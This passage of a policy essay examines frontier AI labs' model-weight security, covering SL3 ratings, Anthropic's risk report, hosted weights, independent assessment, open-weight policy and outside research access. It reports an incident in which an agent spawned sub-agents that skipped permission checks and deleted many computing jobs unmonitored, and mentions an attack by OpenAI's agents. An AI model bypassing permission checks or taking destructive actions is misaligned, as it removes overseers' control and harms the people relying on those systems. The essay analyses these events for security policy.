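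A lab that falls just short of SL3 can claim only SL2, which does not cover insiders or well-organised criminals. ProtoThema takes the rating to mean that the labs can withstand conventional attacks but not advanced espionage, which would follow if they had reached SL3. Summaries of the report do not specify what the labs lack, which could be some paperwork or adequate staff vetting. Nor do they identify the assessors, the date, or whether the labs were tested against RAND's 2024 list or its August 2026 standard.

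Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that news outlets quoted. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required industry and government to cooperate. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* adds that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of staff to security and imposed strict limits on the computers used for development.

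### What Anthropic's August report adds

Anthropic had already conceded much of this. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company says in its 186-page report that its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using new chains of zero-days, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. The admission about its own protections is good evidence, because Anthropic has nothing to gain from looking weak, but its claim about rivals deserves less trust because it knows much less about their defences.

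Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as labs make it harder to distill their models or misuse them through customer accounts.

The report lists ten controls that protect the weights, including limits on outbound data, two-person approval for access, a list of permitted software, and hourly identity checks on people with powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version without revealing which six, so any given control is more likely than not to have an undisclosed limitation.

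The incidents in the report are more informative than the list. In one, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs disappeared. It thinks the deletion was a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm that because it was not logging the employee's AI use.

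In the other incident, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, after Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access the same day, and nobody took any weights. It is unclear whether this is the same incident as the online group's use of Mythos that month.

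Anthropic's own monitoring did not raise the alarm in either case, which matters because limits on outbound data help protect the weights only if somebody notices the intruder.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April and took precedence over some research. By the company's account, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The August report covers the period up to mid-July, so it already reflects much of this work. The December rating suggests that the work still fell short of a clear SL3.

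### The problem of hosted weights

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's security can be no better than that of the companies whose machines run its models. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate spies, which should include a spying team at a company that hosts its weights. Such a team would have physical access to the machines, so the post argues that Anthropic is unlikely to withstand it and is probably breaking its own policy.

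The counterargument from inside Anthropic is that the weights are highly protected even against partners' staff who can touch the machines but have no authorised access to the model. Confidential computing could protect the weights from an ordinary technician, but the TEE.fail attack suggests that it may not stop a skilled team with physical access. Who is right therefore depends on how well Anthropic's partners guard and supervise their own technicians, which no public document establishes. The lab and its critics can also read the same promise differently because the policy does not define the attackers precisely.

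### Checking a rating that has to stay secret

A lab cannot publish a full account of its defences without helping attackers, but an outsider can examine the secret evidence and publish a conclusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has done this for a different risk. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used non-public material from Anthropic and found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion, so METR was evidently free to disagree in public.

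Weight security has had no comparable public review. Anthropic requires an outside review of a whole risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its redactions would prevent an outside expert from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but this check does not examine whether the defences work.

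Testing the defences is more convincing than reading about them, but tests can disprove a rating much faster than they can confirm one. Suppose a lab claims that an attack of the kind SL3 covers has less than a 10 per cent chance of success. To be 95 per cent confident of that from tests alone, it would need 29 independent attempts in a row to fail. At RAND's limit of $1 million each, the attempts could cost $29 million, and if each took three months, running them one after another would take more than seven years. But a single success in the first few attempts would cast serious doubt on the claim.

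An assessor therefore has to combine a few realistic attacks with an inspection of the controls. The assessor could publish the verdict, the date, the version of SL3 and whether the review included partners' data centres, while keeping the weaknesses secret. This would tell a foreign spy little, and the public would learn much more than it did from the December ratings, which came from unnamed people describing assessments that nobody else can see.

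The assessor also needs to be independent. A security company that depends on a few labs for its income has a reason to be lenient, and labs will prefer lenient assessors. A government body could choose the assessors or pay them out of a levy on all large developers. It would have to guard the results carefully, since a collection of every lab's weaknesses would be an excellent target. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems, and Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this.

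### Government help, mandates or neither

Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and later served as deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The best argument for a requirement is that a theft would hurt many people besides the lab. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and $1 billion of extra security would reduce the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The lab would decline to spend the $1 billion, because it would avoid an expected loss of only $500 million. For society, including the lab, the same spending would avoid an expected loss of $5.5 billion.

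Competition makes this worse, because a lab that delays a model to improve its security may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic gives much the same reason for no longer promising SL4-type protection on its own. A rule that applied to every large developer would remove some of that pressure, at least among companies the government can regulate.

One argument for leaving security to the companies is that the threat changes quickly. A law that had copied RAND's 2024 list would now give labs far too long to install critical updates. Engineers inside a lab also know its systems far better than a regulator does, and a company that has spent billions on a model already has good reason to guard it. Governments, too, have done a poor job of protecting their own secrets, as the theft of security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management showed.

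Those are good arguments against writing particular controls into law, but they don't justify letting a lab hide a theft or be the only judge of its own security. A duty to report any confirmed theft of weights confidentially, whether or not anyone was hurt, would put almost no burden on an honest lab and would close the gap in California's law. Regular independent tests would be a greater burden, but labs could still choose how to defend themselves. Anthropic (2026) itself argues that transparency is not sufficient for advanced AI, in a policy proposal that would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months.

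A legal requirement to reach SL3 also looks achievable for frontier labs, since RAND's controls should take them no more than a year to introduce and the leading two labs are apparently close to meeting it. Lawmakers would have to let the standard change as attacks improve. If Anthropic is right that nobody can yet stop the most sophisticated insiders and states, requiring SL4 or SL5 now would either halt frontier development or tempt regulators to accept weak evidence of compliance.

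At those levels, labs need things that only a government can supply. Rosen wants the state to give them classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, which would help them decide which attacks to prepare for first. Officials could also warn a lab that a foreign service was trying to recruit one of its employees. But some of the agencies that would help may want access to the models, so any agreement should specify what they may see and who can refuse them.

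## Does the protection justify its cost to research and openness?

Security strong enough to stop a hostile state would slow a lab's own research and keep most outsiders away from its models. Such security is justified only if a theft would give a rival something it would not soon have anyway, measures the lab can realistically take would make theft much less likely, and the harm avoided would outweigh the losses to research and openness. Whether all three conditions hold can vary by model and attacker.

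### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Most estimates put China's best models about half a year behind American ones. In mid-2026 David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months because the United States has restricted access to chips and American labs have made distillation harder.

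Some measures show almost no gap between American and Chinese models. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that only 2.7 per cent separated the top models from each country. But a small difference in scores can take months to close, and estimates of the lag depend heavily on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on one popular index. On Epoch AI's index, which accounts for each test's difficulty, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

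These figures show how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. A thief's gain depends on how long China would need to match the stolen model, which can be longer. scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, would match the general ability of Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's staff first had a version on 24 February, so a spy who copied it that day would have gained about ten months.

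The head start was probably much shorter for hacking, the ability that made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic considered Zhipu's GLM-5.3, whose weights were published in August, comparable to Mythos at hacking. If Anthropic is right, a state that stole Mythos Preview in April would have had about four months before anyone could download a comparable hacking tool.

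CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) proposes judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones. The same test is useful for thefts. A stolen model matters most if it can do something dangerous that the thief's own models cannot, and a model that is several months ahead may or may not have such an ability.

A criminal gang or a small state has no frontier lab, so its alternative to theft is the best open-weight model. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that such models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. The supply of free models may shrink. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of recent ones. China's commerce ministry has also proposed banning exports of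 AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If Chinese labs publish less, stolen American weights will become more valuable to attackers who have relied on Chinese models.

### Unreleased models and faster research

Comparisons of public models leave out the models that labs keep for themselves, which ChinaTalk estimates add about two months to the American lead. ChinaTalk also cites work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, on how much China depends on following American labs. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, but the institute estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap.

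A stolen model would therefore save China more time if American labs managed to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

The same number of months could also matter more once AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes a theft in those conditions. A fictional American company has a model called Agent-2 that roughly triples the pace of its algorithmic research. The company is working on security against insiders and criminal gangs, but is far from able to stop a state. China's leaders consider whether to steal an earlier model or wait for a better one and risk security improving first. Their spies take Agent-2 in February 2027,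 and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks on China's main AI project.

If such a model tripled the speed of algorithmic progress, six months with it would produce as much progress as a year and a half of ordinary work. A rival who stole it could also use it to improve its own methods faster, so the theft could be worth more than the lead alone.

The scenario's assumption about security looks accurate, since the December ratings put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its assumption about research also has some support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI systems were starting to help build their successors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But this does not make a theft in February likely, because a detailed sequence of events can be improbable even if each event is plausible.

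In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform economies over decades because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. If so, a rival that gained a few months by theft would have little time to turn them into a lasting advantage. This argument is stronger for the economy as a whole than for hacking, where a small unit can start using a new tool within days.

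A thief who wants to speed up AI research also needs a lot of computing power, both to run the stolen model and to do experiments. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. If American labs have 16 times as much as China, they could run far more copies of the same model and test far more of its ideas. One theft might let China catch up for one generation of models, but the American labs should then pull ahead again unless China kept stealing models. The advantage in computing power therefore protects much of the American lead in research, but it wouldn't stop a hacking unit from using a stolen model, because hacking takes far less computing power.

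### Would better security make conflict more likely?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the threat of sabotage by rivals to discourage any state from racing for dominance in AI. They argue that a state close to overwhelming dominance would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage its project first, through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on its data centres. They call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still want to keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue groups.

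On this theory, somewhat leaky labs help keep the peace, and SL5 could make conflict more likely. A lab that could keep out China's best spies would also stop the Chinese government from seeing how close the lab was to a breakthrough. The government might then fear the worst and have no way to intervene short of a physical attack.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that sabotage could deter states as nuclear weapons do. One difficulty is knowing when to act, because a government can count missiles but would have to judge an AI project from code, experiments and staff discussions. It might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

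Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, starts from the same fear of sabotage and concludes that labs need much stronger security, even if China catches up and publishes its models. Once AI does most AI research, a lab that lost a few weeks to sabotage might never recover its position, so rivals would have a strong reason to attack.

Thiergart's conclusion seems safer. A lab cannot leave a weakness open to Beijing alone, because criminals and other states could use it too. Governments that want to reassure each other could agree on inspections or exchange information about large training runs. Such agreements would be hard to reach, but a rival would learn more from them than from a stolen chat log, and the lab would not have to leave its weights exposed.

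### Can a company keep out a top state?

Nobody has shown that a company can reliably stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, and Anthropic says no frontier developer meets that standard. The claim that affordable measures make theft much less likely is unproven for such attacks, but it is much stronger for the far more common threats from criminals, most insiders and many routine state operations.

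Security can also be useful if it only delays theft, because a stolen model loses value as rivals catch up. Suppose a new model is eight months ahead and a state needs two months to steal it, which gives the state six months of advantage. If better security made the theft take six months, the state would get only two. A short lead therefore makes delay more valuable and permanent protection less important.

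Delaying theft works only if the state has to start again with each model. An intruder who already has hidden access to the lab's network could copy a new model as soon as training finished. A lab that relies on delay therefore has to search for existing intruders as well as make it harder for new ones to get in.

Some useful measures restrict research and openness fairly little. Amodei says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. The number of fixes is a poor measure of how much safer Anthropic is, because many of the issues may have been minor and a state may need only a few that remain. But fixing a serious flaw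 leaves weaker attackers with one fewer way in and may force a state to use up a rarer tool.

Better protection for weights may also push spies towards other targets. A state that finds the weights too hard to copy can try to recruit a researcher who knows the training methods. Protection may therefore reduce the risk of losing the weights much more than the overall risk of losing something valuable.

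### The cost in time and computing

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model is a rare public example of security slowing a lab's work on its next model. Amodei's stated aim was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders.

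Amodei puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so the six-week delay is about an eighth to a quarter of that. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the delay was for security and how much for alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended.

A six-week delay of this kind breaks even if it lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points and a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead. The expected saving is then 1.4 months, or about six weeks. If the lead at stake were 13 months, a reduction of about 11 points would be enough. Neither reduction seems impossible for a lab that is still fixing basic weaknesses, but no public evidence shows what the six weeks achieved.

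The American lead may shrink by less than six weeks because, as ChinaTalk points out, Chinese labs also have less to copy when American labs hold models back. Amodei argues in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the industry should improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Someone who agrees would count part of the delay as a benefit.

Computing lost to security can be converted into time in the same way. If a 16-fold advantage in computing gives a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Confidential computing that slowed all of a lab's chips by 2 per cent would shorten the lead by about three days, while a 35 per cent slowdown would shorten it by about two months. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that well-designed protection for the chips would reduce the lead only slightly, and that making researchers wait would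 reduce it more.

The losses to research could be severe at SL5, the highest security level. Thiergart says that the extreme compartmentalisation used in most US insider-threat programmes would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI labs. That judgement deserves weight because Thiergart wants labs to reach SL5. Strict vetting would also make hiring harder, and US security clearances take too long for the industry.

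Delays also hurt a lab more if its competitors aren't delayed too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable limits on its pace, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and getting no clear answer. Without one, officials who judge policies by months of lead can justify almost any that protects the lead and reject almost any that slows American labs. Looking only at the lead also leaves out other harms, such as someone using a stolen model to attack a hospital, and the knowledge lost when labs become more secretive.

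### The cost to science and outside scrutiny

Labs that guard their methods publish less. Google published the transformer in 2017, but under the stricter insight security levels, a discovery like that would stay inside one team. Secrecy might have given Google a longer lead, while other researchers would have lost years of work based on the idea. Labs also withhold methods from local competitors, so relaxing their security against espionage would not bring back the older habit of publishing.

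Secrecy about safety research could do more harm. If one lab discovers how to detect that a model is hiding its intentions, every other lab should use the method. Some safety findings also help people build more capable models, so a lab can't simply publish everything its safety team writes. But a general rule against publishing would protect a few useful tricks and leave other labs' models less safe.

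Most outside academics never had access to a closed model's weights, so they lose little directly when a lab protects those weights better. They do lose a chance of getting deeper access later, and the lab gains a respectable reason to refuse it.

Stricter secrecy also gives more power to the few people who know what a lab has built. Rules that stop an employee from passing documents to a foreign spy can also stop a whistleblower from passing them to a regulator. If a lab keeps its best model for internal use, the public may not know what the model can do or how the company uses it. Protection against theft does not prevent misuse by the lab's own leaders. This harm is hard to measure in money or time, and outside scrutiny has to grow with security to offset it.

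### The dispute over open weights

Some AI companies choose to publish their model weights, while closed labs try to protect theirs from theft. On 24 July 2026, soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, technology companies published a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. According to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026), the letter had more than 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM.

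OpenAI signed two days later. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) noted that Google and Anthropic were missing at first. The August version of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the letter, lists Google, Amazon and SpaceX as signatories, but not Anthropic. Microsoft says more than 270 organisations have signed.

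The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. Open models also let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards.

Two events in the summer of 2026 support the arguments for open-weight models. During the attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, because the safeguards on closed models blocked them from examining the malicious code. Anthropic had to switch off its Mythos and Fable 5 models for all customers for 15 days to comply with a US export-control directive. A company running an open model on its own computers would not have faced that interruption.

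Amodei's main objection is that a developer that has released a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). The letter's signatories concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. If an open model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its developer can only warn people, whereas a lab could restrict a closed model the same day.

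The signatories reply that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because intruders can breach them. That reply has some merit given the labs' present security, but theft and publication put a model in different hands. A spy agency that stole a model would probably keep it secret and use it for the state's purposes. Keeping a model closed leaves a risk that one state obtains it, while publishing it makes it certain that anyone can, including defenders and scientists but also criminals who could never have stolen it.

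Both sides have money at stake. Wider use of open models would increase Nvidia's chip sales (Shepard, 2026), while restrictions on open models would help companies that sell closed ones. Sacks and other critics say the scrutiny that Anthropic and OpenAI encourage could lead to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors. OpenAI is harder to place on either side because it signed the letter and has released an open model, but wants openness to operate within a national framework that it has not described in detail. The letter did not commit any company to publishing its best model, which may explain why Google and OpenAI both signed it.

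The argument that security protects incumbents is weak when a lab secures its own weights, because other developers can still publish theirs. It is much stronger against a rule requiring every developer to reach SL3, because meeting RAND's 2024 benchmark takes at least 24 security staff, more than some start-ups employ in total. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by applying the rule only to models above a high capability threshold.

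Such a threshold would still create a conflict for open developers, because a company can't both protect a model's weights from theft and publish them. A security requirement for the most dangerous models would therefore amount to a ban on releasing them openly. The main disagreement is over which abilities, if any, justify that ban. Even Chinese developers have begun to identify such abilities. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' hacking abilities, and later their biological ones, would reach a point where they could do actual harm.

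A ban by the United States alone would not stop others from publishing model weights. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that America's frontier models could already be losing ground to cheaper open ones. American universities would also suffer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open models more freely. Losing open models would hurt most academics much more than better security at Anthropic or OpenAI would.

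The evidence best supports leaving most open models unrestricted and testing the most capable ones before release. Developers and governments would need to agree in advance what test result would justify withholding a model. If a model adds little to what people can already download, banning its release would bring the drawbacks of secrecy with almost no gain in safety.

### Letting outsiders in without letting the weights out

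A lab can protect its weights and still allow outside research. For example, a university team working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might have a method for detecting when a model is lying and want to test it on a closed frontier model. The team would need access to the model's activations, the numbers the network calculates internally as it processes each token, and not just its answers.

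Activations take up a lot of space. Suppose a model produces 10,000 numbers per token at each of 60 layers and stores each in two bytes. That comes to 1.2 megabytes per token, so a million-token test would produce 1.2 terabytes, as much data as the weights of some frontier models. RAND's example quota of 1 gigabyte a month would allow a researcher to export the activations for only about 800 tokens, or a page or two of text. Large numbers of activations could also help a thief work out the weights between the layers.

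The team could instead send its analysis program to the lab, which would run it next to the model and return only the results, not the activations. A simple lie detector might consist of 10,000 numbers, which fit in 20 kilobytes. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the team could do | What would still be missing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer access | Compare answers with known facts | Any view of the activations | Misuse through the API |
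| The lab publishes its own safety findings | Read the lab's results and repeat the method on an open model | A check on the closed model itself | The lab leaves out bad results |
| The lab runs the team's program | Test the detector on the closed model and publish its accuracy | Freedom to explore quickly | Data hidden in the program's output |
| Places inside the lab for vetted researchers | Explore activations, question staff and change the experiment | Copies of the weights | A dishonest or compromised researcher |
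| Lighter protection for older models | Study an older model closely, perhaps on the team's own machines | Results for the newest model | Old weights reveal methods still in use |
| Open weights | Anything its computers can handle | Nothing, for that model | Nobody can recall the weights |

Publishing safety findings is the easiest improvement, and any lab can start immediately. It works best if the lab describes its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them on open models. But a detector that works on Kimi K3 might fail on Claude, and outsiders would have to trust the lab's account of the closed model. It would help if the lab agreed to publish its results whether or not they were flattering, especially if someone outside the lab knew which tests were planned.

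Staged access goes further by giving researchers more access as their work requires it. The university team might begin with customer access, then submit programs, and get a place inside the lab only if neither was enough. Most teams would never need the last stage, so the lab could concentrate its vetting on a few people.

Anthropic has proposed something close to the last stage for outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that OpenAI has also committed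 to letting independent evaluators in.

Each evaluator is another potential insider threat, but six would add little risk at a lab where hundreds of employees already have sensitive access, provided they met the same security rules. A more serious problem is that a lab choosing its own evaluators could exclude a critic by saying they had failed vetting. An independent body should choose them instead, as with security assessors. It could also hear appeals, and the lab would keep the right to object for specific security reasons. Places for evaluators wouldn't automatically help the university team, which wants to test a scientific method rather than audit the company, so labs would need to reserve some access for research.

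Security tied to capability would limit research and openness mainly for the models where theft matters most. A lab would put its newest and most dangerous models under the strictest controls, then relax them as open-weight models caught up. If open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, the university team could study a model that had recently been at the frontier. A thief would gain few new abilities from that model, although its weights might still reveal training methods that the lab used in later ones.

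The lab would also have a commercial reason to claim that an old model was still too dangerous to share. To prevent that, it could publish in advance the conditions for relaxing its controls and let an independent evaluator decide when the model met them. If the only remaining concern was a secret training method, the lab could keep the weights and let the team run its program on the older model without a strict limit on output.
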